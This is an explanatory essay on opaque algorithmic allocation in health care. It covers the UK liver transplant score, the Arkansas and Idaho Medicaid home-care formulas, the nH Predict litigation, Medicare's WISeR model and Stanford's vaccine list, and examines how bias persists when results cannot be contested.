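If need is measured by the years of life a transplant could add, the score plainly disadvantages younger adults. They can also argue that they didn't cause their illness. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the *Financial Times* that patients found the ranking especially unfair because younger people are often born with liver disease or develop it in childhood, while older patients more often have disease linked to drinking. Many doctors would hesitate to build that distinction into a formula. Trivedi also said that for anyone under 45, "no matter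 how ill, it is impossible for you to score high enough" for priority. The modeling study supports a weaker claim, that many younger patients had to be far sicker than older ones to get priority.

Favoring urgency is defensible, but NHS Blood and Transplant did not present it as a choice. It told patients that the liver would go to whoever stood to benefit most, but because of a limit on the data, the policy in practice was close to sickest first. People who might have argued for or against that policy were arguing about the stated one instead.

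Defending the score on grounds of urgency works only if its predictions are right. The score can rank a 65-year-old too well to join the list above a 35-year-old with very urgent disease, so either UKELD misses a great deal of risk in older people or the waiting-list model exaggerates it. The registry data may not be enough to tell which, because they record survival without a transplant only until a patient receives one. Before 2018, doctors gave livers to the patients they judged sickest, so those who stayed on the list were disproportionately the ones who could wait. If doctors did this more for the young, the young patients left on the list would be more likely to survive without a transplant than young patients in general, and the model would learn to rank the young too low. Nobody seems to have published a check that rules this out.

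### The review

NHS Blood and Transplant began a formal review of the scheme and consulted patients in 2025. Seven patient groups replied jointly in April, in PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025). They accepted that fewer people were dying on the list. They asked the agency to have the calculation peer reviewed and explained clearly, to reconsider the weight given to age, and to count more than five years now that longer records exist. They also wanted the ranking to consider quality of life, which the score leaves out. One patient, who received a transplant at 39 after more than three years on the list, wrote, "I wasn't living; I was existing," and described being too ill to work by the second year.

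The review committee's draft recommendations went well beyond adjusting the cap. PSC Support, a charity for people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease that often begins in young adulthood, described them in its September 2025 response, *NLOS*. The draft proposed a need-based score that included quality of life and clinical factors beyond UKELD, and advised against using age as an unadjusted variable. It also called for an appeals process and a tool people could use to calculate priority scores. These recommendations came seven years after the launch, and well after Harrison's team had built an unofficial calculator.

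A need-based score would not try to measure benefit, so it would remove the five-year comparison that caused the trouble. It would not necessarily help everyone who complained, because people with primary sclerosing cholangitis can be very ill for years without being close to death. For this reason, the charity wants the score to include quality of life and give extra points to groups that would otherwise lose out. But it agreed with the committee that doctors lack validated ways to measure quality of life for this purpose.

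Changes may be harder to carry out than to agree on. In May 2023, after discussion in its committees, the agency set one input, whether the patient was in the hospital, to zero, even though the statistics showed that it mattered. The agency could therefore override the model when it wanted to. Yet PSC Support, citing the draft report, complained that other adjustments agreed by the liver advisers had waited more than five years.

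The committee had finished by December 2025, when Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the work was moving into implementation under Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford. Rowe co-wrote the 2023 letter about the implausible cancer predictions. NHS Blood and Transplant's allocation policy of October 2025 had kept the existing scheme, and by early December 2026 the agency appears to have announced neither a replacement formula nor a date for one. *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (The News International, 2026) reported that the agency changed a separate rule that month, giving children much higher priority for adult donor hearts after doctors and families protested that children waited five times longer than adults.

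## Care cut by rules that patients could not contest

Sarah Meredith learned of the UK liver score by chance and had nowhere to appeal. Disabled people who depend on home care and older people recovering in nursing homes have been in much the same position when a formula cut their hours or ended their stay. They lacked contestability, the practical ability to learn the reason for a decision, dispute it and have it changed.

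Patients can contest a cut to their care only if they are told about it beforehand and given a reason specific enough to answer. They also need access to the rule, because nobody can check a score without knowing how the formula produced it. The reviewer must have the power to change the result. Care must also continue until the case is decided, since someone who cannot get out of bed alone cannot go three months without help while waiting for a hearing.

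Much of the best evidence comes from Medicaid home care in the United States. Each state designs its own rules for who qualifies and how much care they get, as Osman, Paul and Weil explain in *Calculated Need*. Courts treat these benefits as a kind of property, which a state cannot take away without fair procedure. Patients' lawyers have therefore been able to make states hand over documents and answer questions under oath.

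### Arkansas takes the decision away from nurses

Arkansas pays for attendants who help disabled people eat, dress and move around at home. Until 2016, a state nurse assessed each person and used professional judgment to set their weekly hours. Under this system, Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, received 56 hours of care a week. His parents provided the care, according to *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations* (2020).

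In January 2016 the state switched to a system called Resource Utilization Groups. Software used the answers to a 286-question assessment to sort each person into one of 23 groups. The state assigned each group a number of weekly hours of care, from 6 to 81. Nurses could not move a person to another group, even if they thought the result was wrong.

Australia's Support at Home program, which began in November 2025, uses a classification tool to determine how much funding an older person gets. Journalists have reported that there, too, the assessors who visit people at home cannot override the tool.

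Almost half of the people in the Arkansas program lost hours, Judge Smith wrote for a federal appeals court in *Elder v. Gillespie* (2022). Ledgerwood and six others sued, alleging that their hours had fallen by an average of 43%, according to Justia's summary of *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017). The state said many people had gained hours, but recipients complained that it gave no data to support this, according to The Verge's 2018 report, *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*.

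A loss of hours doesn't prove that the new system was wrong. Nurses' judgments differ, and some nurses may have given people more hours than they needed. A formula gives the same hours to two people with the same answers, which is an advantage if the formula is right.

The Markup (2020) reported that the company that put Arkansas's system into software had failed to account properly for diabetes and cerebral palsy, which lowered the hours of care for hundreds of people. Advocates discovered the mistake only after Legal Aid of Arkansas sued. A person with cerebral palsy knew the answers they had given and the hours they got, but the mistake was in how the software turned those answers into hours. The nurse might have noticed that the hours were too low, but could no longer change them.

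The courts mostly ruled on procedure. In November 2016 a federal judge found the notices inadequate and ordered the state to explain each cut in plain terms, with specific references to the method. A year later the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order protecting Ledgerwood and the other plaintiffs, and ruled that they did not have to go through the agency's appeals first. In May 2018 Judge Wendell Griffen barred the state from using the algorithm because it had not given the public adequate notice before adopting it, according to Arkansas Online's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018).

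The state adopted an emergency rule within the week and kept using the formula. Griffen held the agency in contempt for "willful defiance," but the Supreme Court overturned that finding 5-2, as Arkansas Online reported. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, Womack, writing for the court, dismissed the agency's appeal of the ban as moot because the agency had since replaced the rule. The plaintiffs won most of their rulings, but no court decided how many hours of care a person with cerebral palsy should get.

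The replacement took effect in January 2019. Nurses from Optum, the company behind the cost-predicting score, now interview people at home, and another algorithm sorts the answers into tiers. Ginger Elder, Jacquelyn Dearmore and Benjamin Taylor had each received 30 to 33 hours of care a week for years. The state reduced Dearmore's and Taylor's hours and ended Elder's care.

Medicaid rules require a state to continue a person's care during an appeal filed on time. Dearmore, Taylor and Elder all asked for their care to continue, but Arkansas cut it off anyway. Dearmore and Taylor went without services for about three months, and Elder for about two. The state conceded this, called it a mistake, and restored the care once they sued or their lawyer got in touch. The plaintiffs alleged that at least 30 other people had the same experience.

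Smith and the other appeals judges let the suit go ahead in December 2022. The state then settled for almost $500,000 and agreed to fix its appeals process, give better reasons for cuts and track key statistics, according to *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by the patients' lawyers. The lawyers note that people who sue a state over lost benefits usually cannot recover money for them. These plaintiffs got a payment because their lawyers sued individual officials, which is much harder.

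### Idaho's budget formula

Idaho gives disabled adults a yearly budget instead of weekly hours. When it cut many of the budgets in 2011, it called the method a trade secret, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*. Some people said they lost as much as 42%, Courthouse News reported. A federal court blocked the cuts and later ruled on the formula itself. That ruling, the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), describes the formula in unusual detail because the plaintiffs' lawyers had by then obtained the state's records and sworn testimony from the analyst who worked on it.

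An assessor visits the person, talks to a relative or guardian, and fills in a form of about six pages. Software then adds to or subtracts from a starting dollar figure based on each answer. A woman the court calls K.C. started at $24,476.75. The software subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, bringing the total to $30,167.94 before further adjustments. She had to plan a year's care that cost no more than the final amount.

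K.C. could have checked this addition and found nothing wrong with it. The trouble lay in how the state had arrived at the amounts. It began with 3,512 records from 2009 and 2010 and threw out about 1,300 as plainly erroneous. Another 643 had identity numbers that matched nobody in the state's systems. Others were incomplete or absurd, including one person with a budget of $24 million. In the end the state loaded 998 records into its statistical software, which could use only 733, about a fifth of the original number. (The court puts the loss at 66%, which seems to leave out the first 1,300.)

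Idaho replied that 733 records were enough to be statistically significant, but a sample of any size can mislead if the missing records differ from the rest. The state's own analyst found that the region around the city of Caldwell was substantially underrepresented. The records also matched each person's assessment with what Medicaid had paid for them, so the formula appears to have been based on past spending, which understates the needs of people who went without care.

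Idaho itself estimated that the tool gave too little to 10% to 15% of the program's roughly 3,600 participants, or about 360 to 540 people. The state countered that the average participant spent less than their budget, but the average does not show whether the lowest budgets, which were the ones in dispute, were sufficient. Idaho knew it needed to recalculate the formula every year but had not done so, and it had never counted how many people received too little. A program manager testified that the state had meant to test the tool but stopped on legal advice during the case.

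Mistakes in a formula matter less if people can get them corrected. Idaho once let staff reconsider budgets, and they raised 62% of those they reviewed. The state then abolished this step. In its place, a program manager could raise a budget only if the person needed more for their "health and safety," a phrase that neither the legislature nor the agency had defined. The manager told people when they had lost but did not explain why. A hearing officer could send a case back for review but could not change the budget.

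Adults with developmental disabilities had to use this process. A service coordinator testified that almost none of her clients could fill in the request for a hearing without help, and that most could not read the notice. The state said that relatives, guardians and care planners would assist, but 859 participants had no guardian and did not live with a close relative. No one could claim pay specifically for time spent on an appeal. When asked how the state made sure that appeals were filed for people like this, the manager answered, "I'm not aware that we do anything."

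Even a person with a good helper could not examine the most important evidence. Much of the budget depended on a 20-page booklet in which the assessor rated how well someone could do tasks such as copying a circle or saying their last name. The assessor added up the points by hand and copied them onto worksheets, and a difference of a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. People could look at their answers but not copy them, and they could not use the booklet at a hearing. Its publisher feared losing sales and worried that people would learn how to answer.

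To decide whether this was lawful, the court used the Supreme Court's standard test for fair procedure. Under that test, a judge weighs what the person stands to lose, how likely the current procedure is to make a mistake, how much an extra safeguard would help, and how much it would burden the government. Here the person stood to lose their care, copying errors were likely, and nobody could prove one without the booklet. Sharing the relevant pages would be a small burden, because a hearing officer could order everyone to keep them confidential. The court found that withholding the booklet was unconstitutional and that the formula was too unreliable to be lawful.

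The court gave Idaho 90 days to produce plans for testing and improving the formula, defining "health and safety," showing people the booklet and finding each of them a competent helper. The later settlement included a written standard, copies of the completed booklet and clearer notices, as the National Law Review's *Settlement Expands Developmental Disabilities Benefits in Idaho* describes. The state also agreed to make its budget methods public. The problem recurred with a different questionnaire, whose publisher barred Medicaid recipients from seeing the scoring manual. Idaho asked the court to let it comply with that restriction, and a judge refused, according to the ACLU of Idaho (2023).

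Publishing the formula in 2011 would have helped K.C. understand her budget, but it would not have revealed the discarded records, the missing region or the lack of testing. Lawyers uncovered these problems by questioning the analyst. By 2016 they had worked on the case for four years, and the court awarded them $400,234 in fees.

### A forecast of how long a patient needs

Older Americans often go from the hospital to a nursing facility for rehabilitation. In Medicare Advantage, the insurer decides how long it will pay for that care. A UnitedHealth subsidiary called naviHealth uses a tool, nH Predict, to estimate how many days of care a patient should need by comparing the patient with a database of about six million earlier ones (Potter, 2026, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*). Wendell Potter is a former insurance executive who now campaigns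 against the industry's practices.

An accurate forecast of the average patient's need can still be a bad limit on care. Suppose ten similar patients need 10, 12, 14, 15, 16, 17, 19, 22, 25 and 30 days. The average is 18, so a forecast of 18 is right for the group. If the insurer stops paying on day 18, four patients lose a total of 24 days of care they need, while the six who recovered sooner have no use for the extra days.

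The length of past stays, like past costs, may understate need, because some patients will have gone home when their insurer stopped paying or when they could not afford to stay.

Gene Lokken was 91 when he fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation. His family thought he needed more and paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate and other patients sued in November 2023, alleging that the company used an AI tool, nH Predict, to override doctors and deny care. The class could include thousands of people in 21 states, according to Payerchin's *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients' health insurance coverage, lawsuit says*.

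Potter writes that naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the forecast, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. For a forecast of 18 days, 1% is about four hours. Even if the target applied only to the average stay, other patients would have to leave early to offset each one who stayed a week longer than forecast.

UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage determinations, and in court it has called that idea a "faulty premise." It also argues that federal Medicare law overrides the plaintiffs' claims, that they sued the wrong party and that they should have completed Medicare's appeals before suing, according to the parties' *Joint Status Report* (2025).

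The judge dismissed several claims because federal law displaced them, but he let the breach of contract claim proceed. UnitedHealthcare's plan documents had promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions. The case therefore depends on who made the decisions, and the plaintiffs do not have to show that the forecasts were inaccurate.

This limits what the suit will reveal. In its *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (March 2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota required UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, what the company expected to gain from it, whether the tool was designed to replace doctors' decisions, and how the company evaluated and paid the staff involved. UnitedHealth does not have to produce the tool's data, rules, source code or medical guidelines, because the court considered them irrelevant to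 the contract. An outside expert would need much of that material to test whether the forecasts are too short for some groups of patients.

The same order cites a 2024 Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase fits the plaintiffs' account, but naviHealth also brought its own staff and procedures, so the increase does not show how much the software contributed.

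By late 2026 no court had ruled on whether nH Predict decided anyone's care. In August, UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026) sought to add a defense based on the principle that courts should not second-guess prices filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs, who claim they overpaid for their insurance, objected in *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) that the company had waited too long. Under Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), they have until December 31 to ask to sue on behalf of everyone affected, and the case should be ready for trial around December 2027.

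Humana, which also used nH Predict, faces a similar class action. Cigna faces a separate suit alleging that its doctors used a system called PxDx to reject claims in batches, at about one claim a second.

### What a 90% reversal rate means

The 90% error rate that social media posts often attribute to nH Predict comes from the Lokken complaint, where it is the share of appealed denials that the insurer or a later reviewer reversed. The plaintiffs also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appeal.

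At those rates, patients appeal 20 of every 10,000 denials and win 18 of the appeals. Nobody reviews the other 9,980. A 90% success rate on appeal is therefore compatible with an overall error rate anywhere from 0.18%, if all the unreviewed denials were correct, to 99.98%, if all of them were wrong.

The same calculation applies to Medicare Advantage as a whole, using figures that Potter quotes from KFF, the health policy research group. Insurers denied 3.2 million requests for prior authorization in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of the denials, and more than 80% of those appeals succeeded.

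| | Denials | Appealed | Reversed | Possible share of denials that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nH Predict, as alleged, per 10,000 denials | 10,000 | 20 | 18 | 0.18% to 99.98% |
| All Medicare Advantage prior authorization, 2023 | 3.2 million | About 380,000 | More than 300,000 | About 10% to 98% |

The table also counts every reversal as a corrected mistake, but sometimes the insurer had reasonable grounds to refuse a request until the doctor sent in a missing record. The two rows differ greatly in how many people appeal, probably in part because one covers all kinds of care that need approval and the other comes from a complaint about stays in nursing facilities.

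People who appeal are more likely than others to have a strong case, a determined doctor or a relative with time to spare, so their success rate probably overstates the error rate for everyone else. In Idaho, for example, staff raised 62% of the budgets they reconsidered, while the state thought that only 10% to 15% of all its budgets were too low.

Estimating the error rate requires reviewing a random sample of denials, including those that nobody appealed. The HHS inspector general did this in a 2022 report on 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers. Reviewers examined 250 refusals of prior authorization from one week in June 2019 and found that 13% met Medicare's coverage rules, so the insurers should probably have approved them. That is far below 90%, but if the same share held in 2023, insurers wrongly refused more than 400,000 requests that year, which is more than the total number of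 appeals.

None of these numbers measures how accurate nH Predict's forecasts are. A denial can be wrong even when the forecast was right, if staff treated an average as a limit. Appeal statistics also don't capture forecasts that overestimated a patient's stay, since patients don't complain about those.

Few patients appeal, partly because those whose coverage is ending must choose between leaving care and running up a bill, and because a final decision can take months or years. According to The Regulatory Review's *When Algorithms Decide Who Gets Health Care*, law professor Jennifer Oliva argues that insurers can use predictive models to pick out expensive patients who are unlikely to live through a long appeal. She is describing what insurers are able to do, and no court has found that an insurer has done it.

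### Medicare pays companies to review requests

Traditional Medicare, the government-run plan, has seldom required prior authorization, which is approval before treatment. In 2023 it made fewer than 400,000 of these reviews, about one for every hundred people, while Medicare Advantage insurers made nearly two per person. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, began testing wider use of prior authorization in six states through the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model.

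WISeR covers a short list of treatments that CMS considers prone to waste, such as skin substitutes for wounds, some implanted nerve stimulators and a type of keyhole surgery for arthritic knees. Technology companies use AI to help review doctors' requests for approval, but only a licensed clinician can refuse one. A doctor can skip the request, but CMS then has the claim reviewed before it pays.

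CMS pays the companies a share of the spending that their reviews prevent. This gives them a reason to find waste, and some of the treatments on the list have a poor record. But the companies earn as much from a wrongful refusal that nobody appeals as from a justified one. If patients in traditional Medicare appeal as rarely as those in Medicare Advantage, most mistaken refusals will stand.

A CMS spokesman said that the use of AI would be "subject to strict oversight" and that automated tools would support clinical decisions without replacing them, Raw Story reported. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the program's records in March 2026. It concluded from the first batch that WISeR had led to delays, denials, "operational chaos" and reports of patient harm, and it published more than 800 further pages in October (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026, *New Records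 Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment*). The group opposes this use of AI, and reports of harm do not show how common the harm is. To show that, CMS would have to publish the number of requests, refusals, appeals and reversals for each company, and have someone check a sample of the refusals.

### Missing comparisons by race and income

The Arkansas mistake is a clear case of biased allocation. People with diabetes or cerebral palsy got fewer hours of care than the state's own rule should have given them, because of their diagnosis. In Idaho, the budgets of hundreds of disabled people were probably too small, and the appeals process favored people with a capable relative. The claims against UnitedHealth remain allegations.

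None of these cases produced a comparison by race or income. The lawyers had little reason to make one, because they could win by showing that a notice was vague or a booklet was secret. The Idaho plaintiffs did allege discrimination, but they argued that the state limited their budgets in ways it did not limit care for people with other kinds of disability. The court rejected that claim, reasoning that every program has a budget.

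The data are also limited. Medicaid home care is for people with low incomes, so its records cannot show how richer people would have fared. The national totals for Medicare Advantage denials and appeals are not broken down by patient group. Researchers also need a way to measure patients' needs that does not depend on the formula. Obermeyer and colleagues had blood tests, but in home care the best record of what a person can do is often the same questionnaire that feeds the algorithm. If assessors underrate the difficulties of one group, both the formula and the check on it will be wrong in the same direction.

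Alex Hoagland, Olivia Yu and Michal Horný found in 2024 that US insurers denied claims for preventive care more often when the patient had a low income or was Asian, Black or Hispanic. Their study did not examine whether algorithms caused the difference.

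## Why opacity lets bias last

The cases so far suggest why a biased rule can survive for years. The explanation has five steps.

1. Some allocation rules are biased.
2. No single patient or doctor can see the bias, because it is a difference between groups.
3. The people who could see it lack either access to the data or a reason to look.
4. The bias therefore goes uncorrected.
5. The rule's results enter the data that later versions learn from.

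The cost-predicting score, the kidney equation and the Arkansas software establish the first step. The other four steps hold in some cases but not others.

### Who could notice

At the threshold for automatic enrollment, Black patients had on average one more chronic condition than White patients with the same cost-predicting score. In a family doctor's practice of 1,500 patients that resembles that hospital as a whole, the score would mark about 45 for enrollment, 8 of them Black. Suppose the number of conditions has a standard deviation of 2.5 within each group. Even if the groups did not really differ, chance would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, almost a third of the time, so a doctor who counted the conditions in the charts would learn very little. Obermeyer and colleagues could detect the difference because they had the records of nearly 50,000 patients.

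Patients have even less information. A patient whose score keeps them out of a program loses no existing care and probably doesn't know the program exists. When a rule cuts care that people already receive, as in Arkansas, they notice, but each person sees only their own loss.

Outside researchers could find such patterns but rarely get the data, because the owners of large algorithms usually keep them proprietary. Obermeyer and colleagues note that outsiders can document a disparity without learning its cause. The maker of the cost-predicting score could presumably have compared Black and White patients in its own records long before the researchers contacted it, but companies with the data often have no reason to look for such patterns.

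Hospitals check for bias less often than they check for accuracy. Among US hospitals that used machine learning in their records systems in 2023, 62.6% reported evaluating the accuracy of all or most of their models, while 45% assessed bias, according to *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*. These figures rose to 70.7% and 56.9% in 2024, but a hospital can check for bias and still miss it. For example, a hospital that tested the cost-predicting score against cost would have found it fair.

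A hospital can find a bias without knowing how to remove it. *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* (Gadhoumi, Senior and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 35 studies of ways to reduce bias. Most of the studies reported success, but none tested its method in a working clinic. The review covers studies published up to November 2022, so it leaves out any later trials.

### Feeding the next ranking

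In the eight-patient example, the last place in the program went to A3, who cost $6,000, ahead of the sicker B4, who cost $5,600. Suppose enrollment adds $1,000 a year to a patient's recorded spending because the nurse arranges overdue tests and appointments. In the second year, A3's recorded spending is $7,000 and B4's is still $5,600, so the gap grows from $400 to $1,400.

The gap then stays at $1,400, but the bias is now harder to undo. At the start, B4 would have overtaken A3 if the health system had raised its spending on group B from $1,400 per condition to just over $1,500. After a year of enrollment, it would have to spend more than $1,750 per condition.

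Enrollment can also lower a patient's costs, since extra-care programs can prevent expensive emergencies. If it lowers A3's costs by $1,000 on balance, to $5,000, B4 gets the place in the second year. B4's costs then fall to $4,600, A3's return to $6,000, and A3 gets the place back in the third year. The two patients would take turns, although B4 is sicker throughout.

At the hospital in the 2019 study, feedback of either kind was probably weak. The program enrolled only 1.3% of the sample, and the maker trained the score on national data, so enrollment there can hardly have changed what the model learned. Enrollment could still have changed a patient's own score, because the model used past costs as an input.

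Feedback matters more when a rule limits care for everyone it scores. In an earlier example, ten similar nursing home patients needed between 10 and 30 days of care, and 18 on average. If an insurer stops paying on day 18 and everyone still there goes home, the average recorded stay falls to 15.6 days, and so would a forecast trained on those stays. Enforcing that forecast as a limit would lower the next one to 14.5 days, although nobody had recovered faster. It is not publicly known whether UnitedHealth adds such shortened stays to the database behind nH Predict.

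*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar loop in a hypothetical example about ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A model predicts that a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant has a 9% chance of survival, and the hospital reserves the machine for patients with a predicted chance above 10%. Patients like this one stop getting ECMO, more of them die, and the retrained model predicts 0%. If the technology improves, the hospital won't find out that it could now save them, because it no longer puts any of them on the machine.

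Routine monitoring can hide this problem instead of catching it. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) proved that a model can harm a group of patients and still rank patients by risk as well as before, or better. Their example is radiotherapy for people with end-stage cancer, illustrated here with invented numbers. A hospital treats 100 patients with slow-growing tumors and 100 with fast-growing ones, and after six months 70 and 40 of them are alive. The hospital then stops treating patients with fast-growing tumors, whose predicted survival is worse, to spare them side effects it considers pointless. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiation, so only 20 of these patients now survive six months. Those 20 additional deaths make the model look better, because they raise the chance that it ranks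 a random survivor above a random non-survivor, counting ties as half, from 65% to 75%.

The proof covers a simple case, with one yes-or-no characteristic and a previous policy that treated everyone alike, and does not show how often this happens. The US rule that matches the best kidneys to patients with the longest predicted survival has a similar structure, because a better kidney itself helps the prediction come true.

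A good model tends to look less accurate when the patients at highest risk receive a treatment that works. If doctors give fluids to patients whose blood pressure the model predicts will fall, and the fluids work, the model appears to have overestimated the risk. Retraining it on those records could lead it to rate such patients as safe. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* warns that such updates can remove useful signals. Someone who monitors only accuracy could therefore keep the harmful cancer model and withdraw the useful blood pressure model.

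### One rule for everyone

Many hospitals use the same products, so one mistake can reach patients across a country. Two-thirds of US hospitals used predictive AI in 2025, according to *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*. Of those, 74% got models from the company that supplies their electronic records, and just over half of all hospitals used Epic's records system.

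Suppose 100 hospitals each use their own method to estimate how much care a group needs, and each estimate is typically off by 10%, some too high and some too low. If the errors are independent, the average of the 100 estimates is typically off by only about 1%, and a patient whose needs one hospital underestimates may do better at another. If all 100 buy the same score and it is 10% too low, every hospital underestimates the group's needs, and switching hospitals doesn't help.

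This argument supports human judgment only to the extent that people make different mistakes. Obermeyer and colleagues cite research showing that doctors perceive Black patients differently, for example in how much pain they think those patients can tolerate. If most doctors share a prejudice, they make similar errors, which don't cancel out.

Variation among transplant centers also makes mistakes easier to spot. When each British center chose its own patients, a center that passed over young adults would have differed from its neighbors. Since 2018 the national score has ranked many young adults low at every center, so there is no other region to compare.

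On the other hand, a single rule is easier to correct than a different one at each program. The US transplant network used one policy to remove race from estimates of kidney function at every program, and a second to restore lost waiting time.

### Stanford's vaccine list

In December 2020, Stanford Medicine, the university's health system in California, used a formula to rank its staff for its first 5,000 doses of COVID-19 vaccine. Only seven of its more than 1,300 residents, who are doctors in training, made the list, according to Michigan Public's *Stanford Apologizes After Vaccine Allocation Leaves Out Nearly All Medical Residents* (2020). Many residents treated COVID-19 patients every day, while senior doctors who had worked from home since March were on the list.

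The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Medicine tosses original algorithm* (2020) describes a slide that scores each employee from 0 to 3.48 on factors such as age, the prevalence of COVID-19 and state guidelines. The formula favored people over 65 or under 25, and most residents fall in between. It also counted the unit where someone worked, but residents rotate between units and had no assigned location to enter, according to Route Fifty's *Only Seven of Stanford’s First 5,000 Vaccines Were Designated for Medical Residents* (2020). A resident told reporters that the list had also passed over some critical care and infectious-disease doctors, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Stanford ‘neglecting its front-line workers’ in COVID-19 vaccine rollout, doctors say* (2020).

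The cutoff made the problem easy to miss, because a check of the first 10,000 doses would have found little wrong. Mary Leonard, who chaired the pediatrics department, wrote that the formula placed most residents in that group, and that leaders had not recognized that almost none would be in the first 5,000.

The chief residents wrote on Thursday, December 17, that they understood leaders had known of the error since Tuesday and had released the list anyway. The chief medical officer, Niraj Sehgal, declined to comment on that but said staff had treated lists meant for review as final. On Friday, residents protested at a photo opportunity the hospital had planned to celebrate its first vaccinations, according to BigDATAwire's *Algorithm Gets the Blame for COVID-19 Vaccine Snafu* (2020). Stanford apologized the same day. By Monday night, more than 600 residents and fellows had received shots,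 and departments were deciding who went first.

The residents could expose the result without seeing the formula, which Stanford had not explained when NPR asked. Because they worked together, they knew who had a dose and who treated COVID-19 patients. They also got the news at the same time and could gather outside the hospital the next morning. Patients whom a cost-predicting score passes over generally do not know one another, so they cannot easily compare their cases or protest together.

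In Stanford's defense, Sehgal pointed out that giving more weight to severe illness or death favors older staff, while giving more weight to direct care of COVID-19 patients favors others, and reasonable people can disagree about which should count more. But the formula seems to have scored exposure by a person's usual job, so a 68-year-old who now saw patients only by video could still rank as highly exposed.

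### Who answers for a bad ranking

"Our algorithm…clearly didn't work," a Stanford manager told the protesters. One resident answered in an email to NPR that "algorithms are made by people," and that people had reviewed the results several times. Ross and Brodwin (2020) agreed with the resident in *3 lessons learned from issues with Stanford's vaccine distribution algorithm*. The formula used no machine learning, only instructions that people had written. Andrew Beam, an epidemiologist at Harvard, told Ross and Brodwin that Stanford could have asked staff to enter their age, job and level of training, and seen before the release how few residents would qualify.

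Stanford wrote the formula, ran it and employed the people it ranked, so it could not blame anyone else for long. Responsibility is easier to shift when a hospital buys a score from a vendor. Optum responded to the 2019 study by saying that hospitals and doctors are supposed to use their own expertise. A hospital can reply that the vendor keeps the model secret, and a doctor can reply that the list was already made. The doctors in that study corrected very little of the list's bias. UnitedHealth denies that its forecasting tool makes coverage decisions. Each of them may be partly right, but none of these answers makes anyone responsible for comparing results across groups.

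Putting that job on the user has its own problems. According to *Introducing the Team Card* (Modise, Alborzi Avanaki and colleagues, 2025), critics of a 2022 US proposal to extend bans on discrimination in health care to clinical algorithms objected that clinicians lack the technical skill to audit software and often have no access to its inner workings. The American Medical Association wants developers and users to share the responsibility.

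### How long it took

The table compares how long several rules were in use before their problems became public.

| Rule | First used | Time until the problem became public | Rule published? | Could outsiders compare results across groups? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford vaccine ranking | 2020 | About a day | No | Yes, staff knew who got a dose |
| COVID-19 relief by past revenue | 2020 | Less than a year | Yes | Yes, from payments and county health data |
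| Area Deprivation Index in Medicare payments | 2023 | Less than a year | Inputs only | Yes, anyone could look up a neighborhood |
| UK liver score, effect on cancer patients | 2018 | 5 years | Yes | Not readily |
| UK liver score, effect on younger adults | 2018 | More than 5 years | Yes | Not readily |
| Idaho home-care budgets | 2011 | Up to 5 years | No | No |
| Cost-predicting score | 2013 or earlier | At least 6 years | No | No |
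| Race term in kidney equations | 1999 | About 20 years | Yes | Not readily |

Arkansas is hard to place, since people noticed their cuts at once but advocates found the software mistake only after a lawsuit.

Visible results seem to fit the pattern better than published rules do, because outsiders could compare groups in all three of the quick cases. Stanford had not published the formula that critics exposed fastest, while the slowest case involved an equation in medical journals. Money may also have helped, since the relief formula and the deprivation index directed a lot of public funds, which gives researchers a reason to look. The index had been online for years before it affected these payments, and the critical papers came out in the year it did.

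Eight examples are not enough to separate these causes. They also leave out biased rules that nobody has exposed yet, so the typical delay is probably longer than the table suggests. Publishing the formulas still helped later, because it let Harrison's team build its liver calculator and let critics redo the kidney arithmetic.

The liver score fits this explanation less well, because a patient group predicted the effect on younger adults in 2015, before the scheme began. The group had a sound argument but no results to support it. The developers had results from simulations, and Narayanan and colleagues write that in retrospect these contained clear signs that the score would not do its stated job well. Nobody with the power to change the five-year cap had to respond to the group's warning, and outsiders did not produce the missing results until 2024.

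Something similar happened at Stanford over a much shorter time. If the chief residents were right, the leaders knew about the problem on Tuesday but changed course only when staff were protesting outside and reporters were calling. People waiting for a liver are ill and live all over the country, so they can apply far less pressure. The same is true of patients whose insurers refuse care, few of whom appeal. Bias can therefore last even when people see it, if they cannot make the owner of the rule act.

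### Human judgment is opaque too

The strongest case against blaming algorithms is that the people they replace are even harder to check. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, argue that algorithms can make discrimination easier to prove. A manager who turns down a woman for a job may lie about the reason or not know it. Nobody can rerun the manager's decision with the applicant's sex changed. Statistics often can't settle the matter either, because a firm may have hired only ten people in five years, and twenty qualifications could explain the choices.

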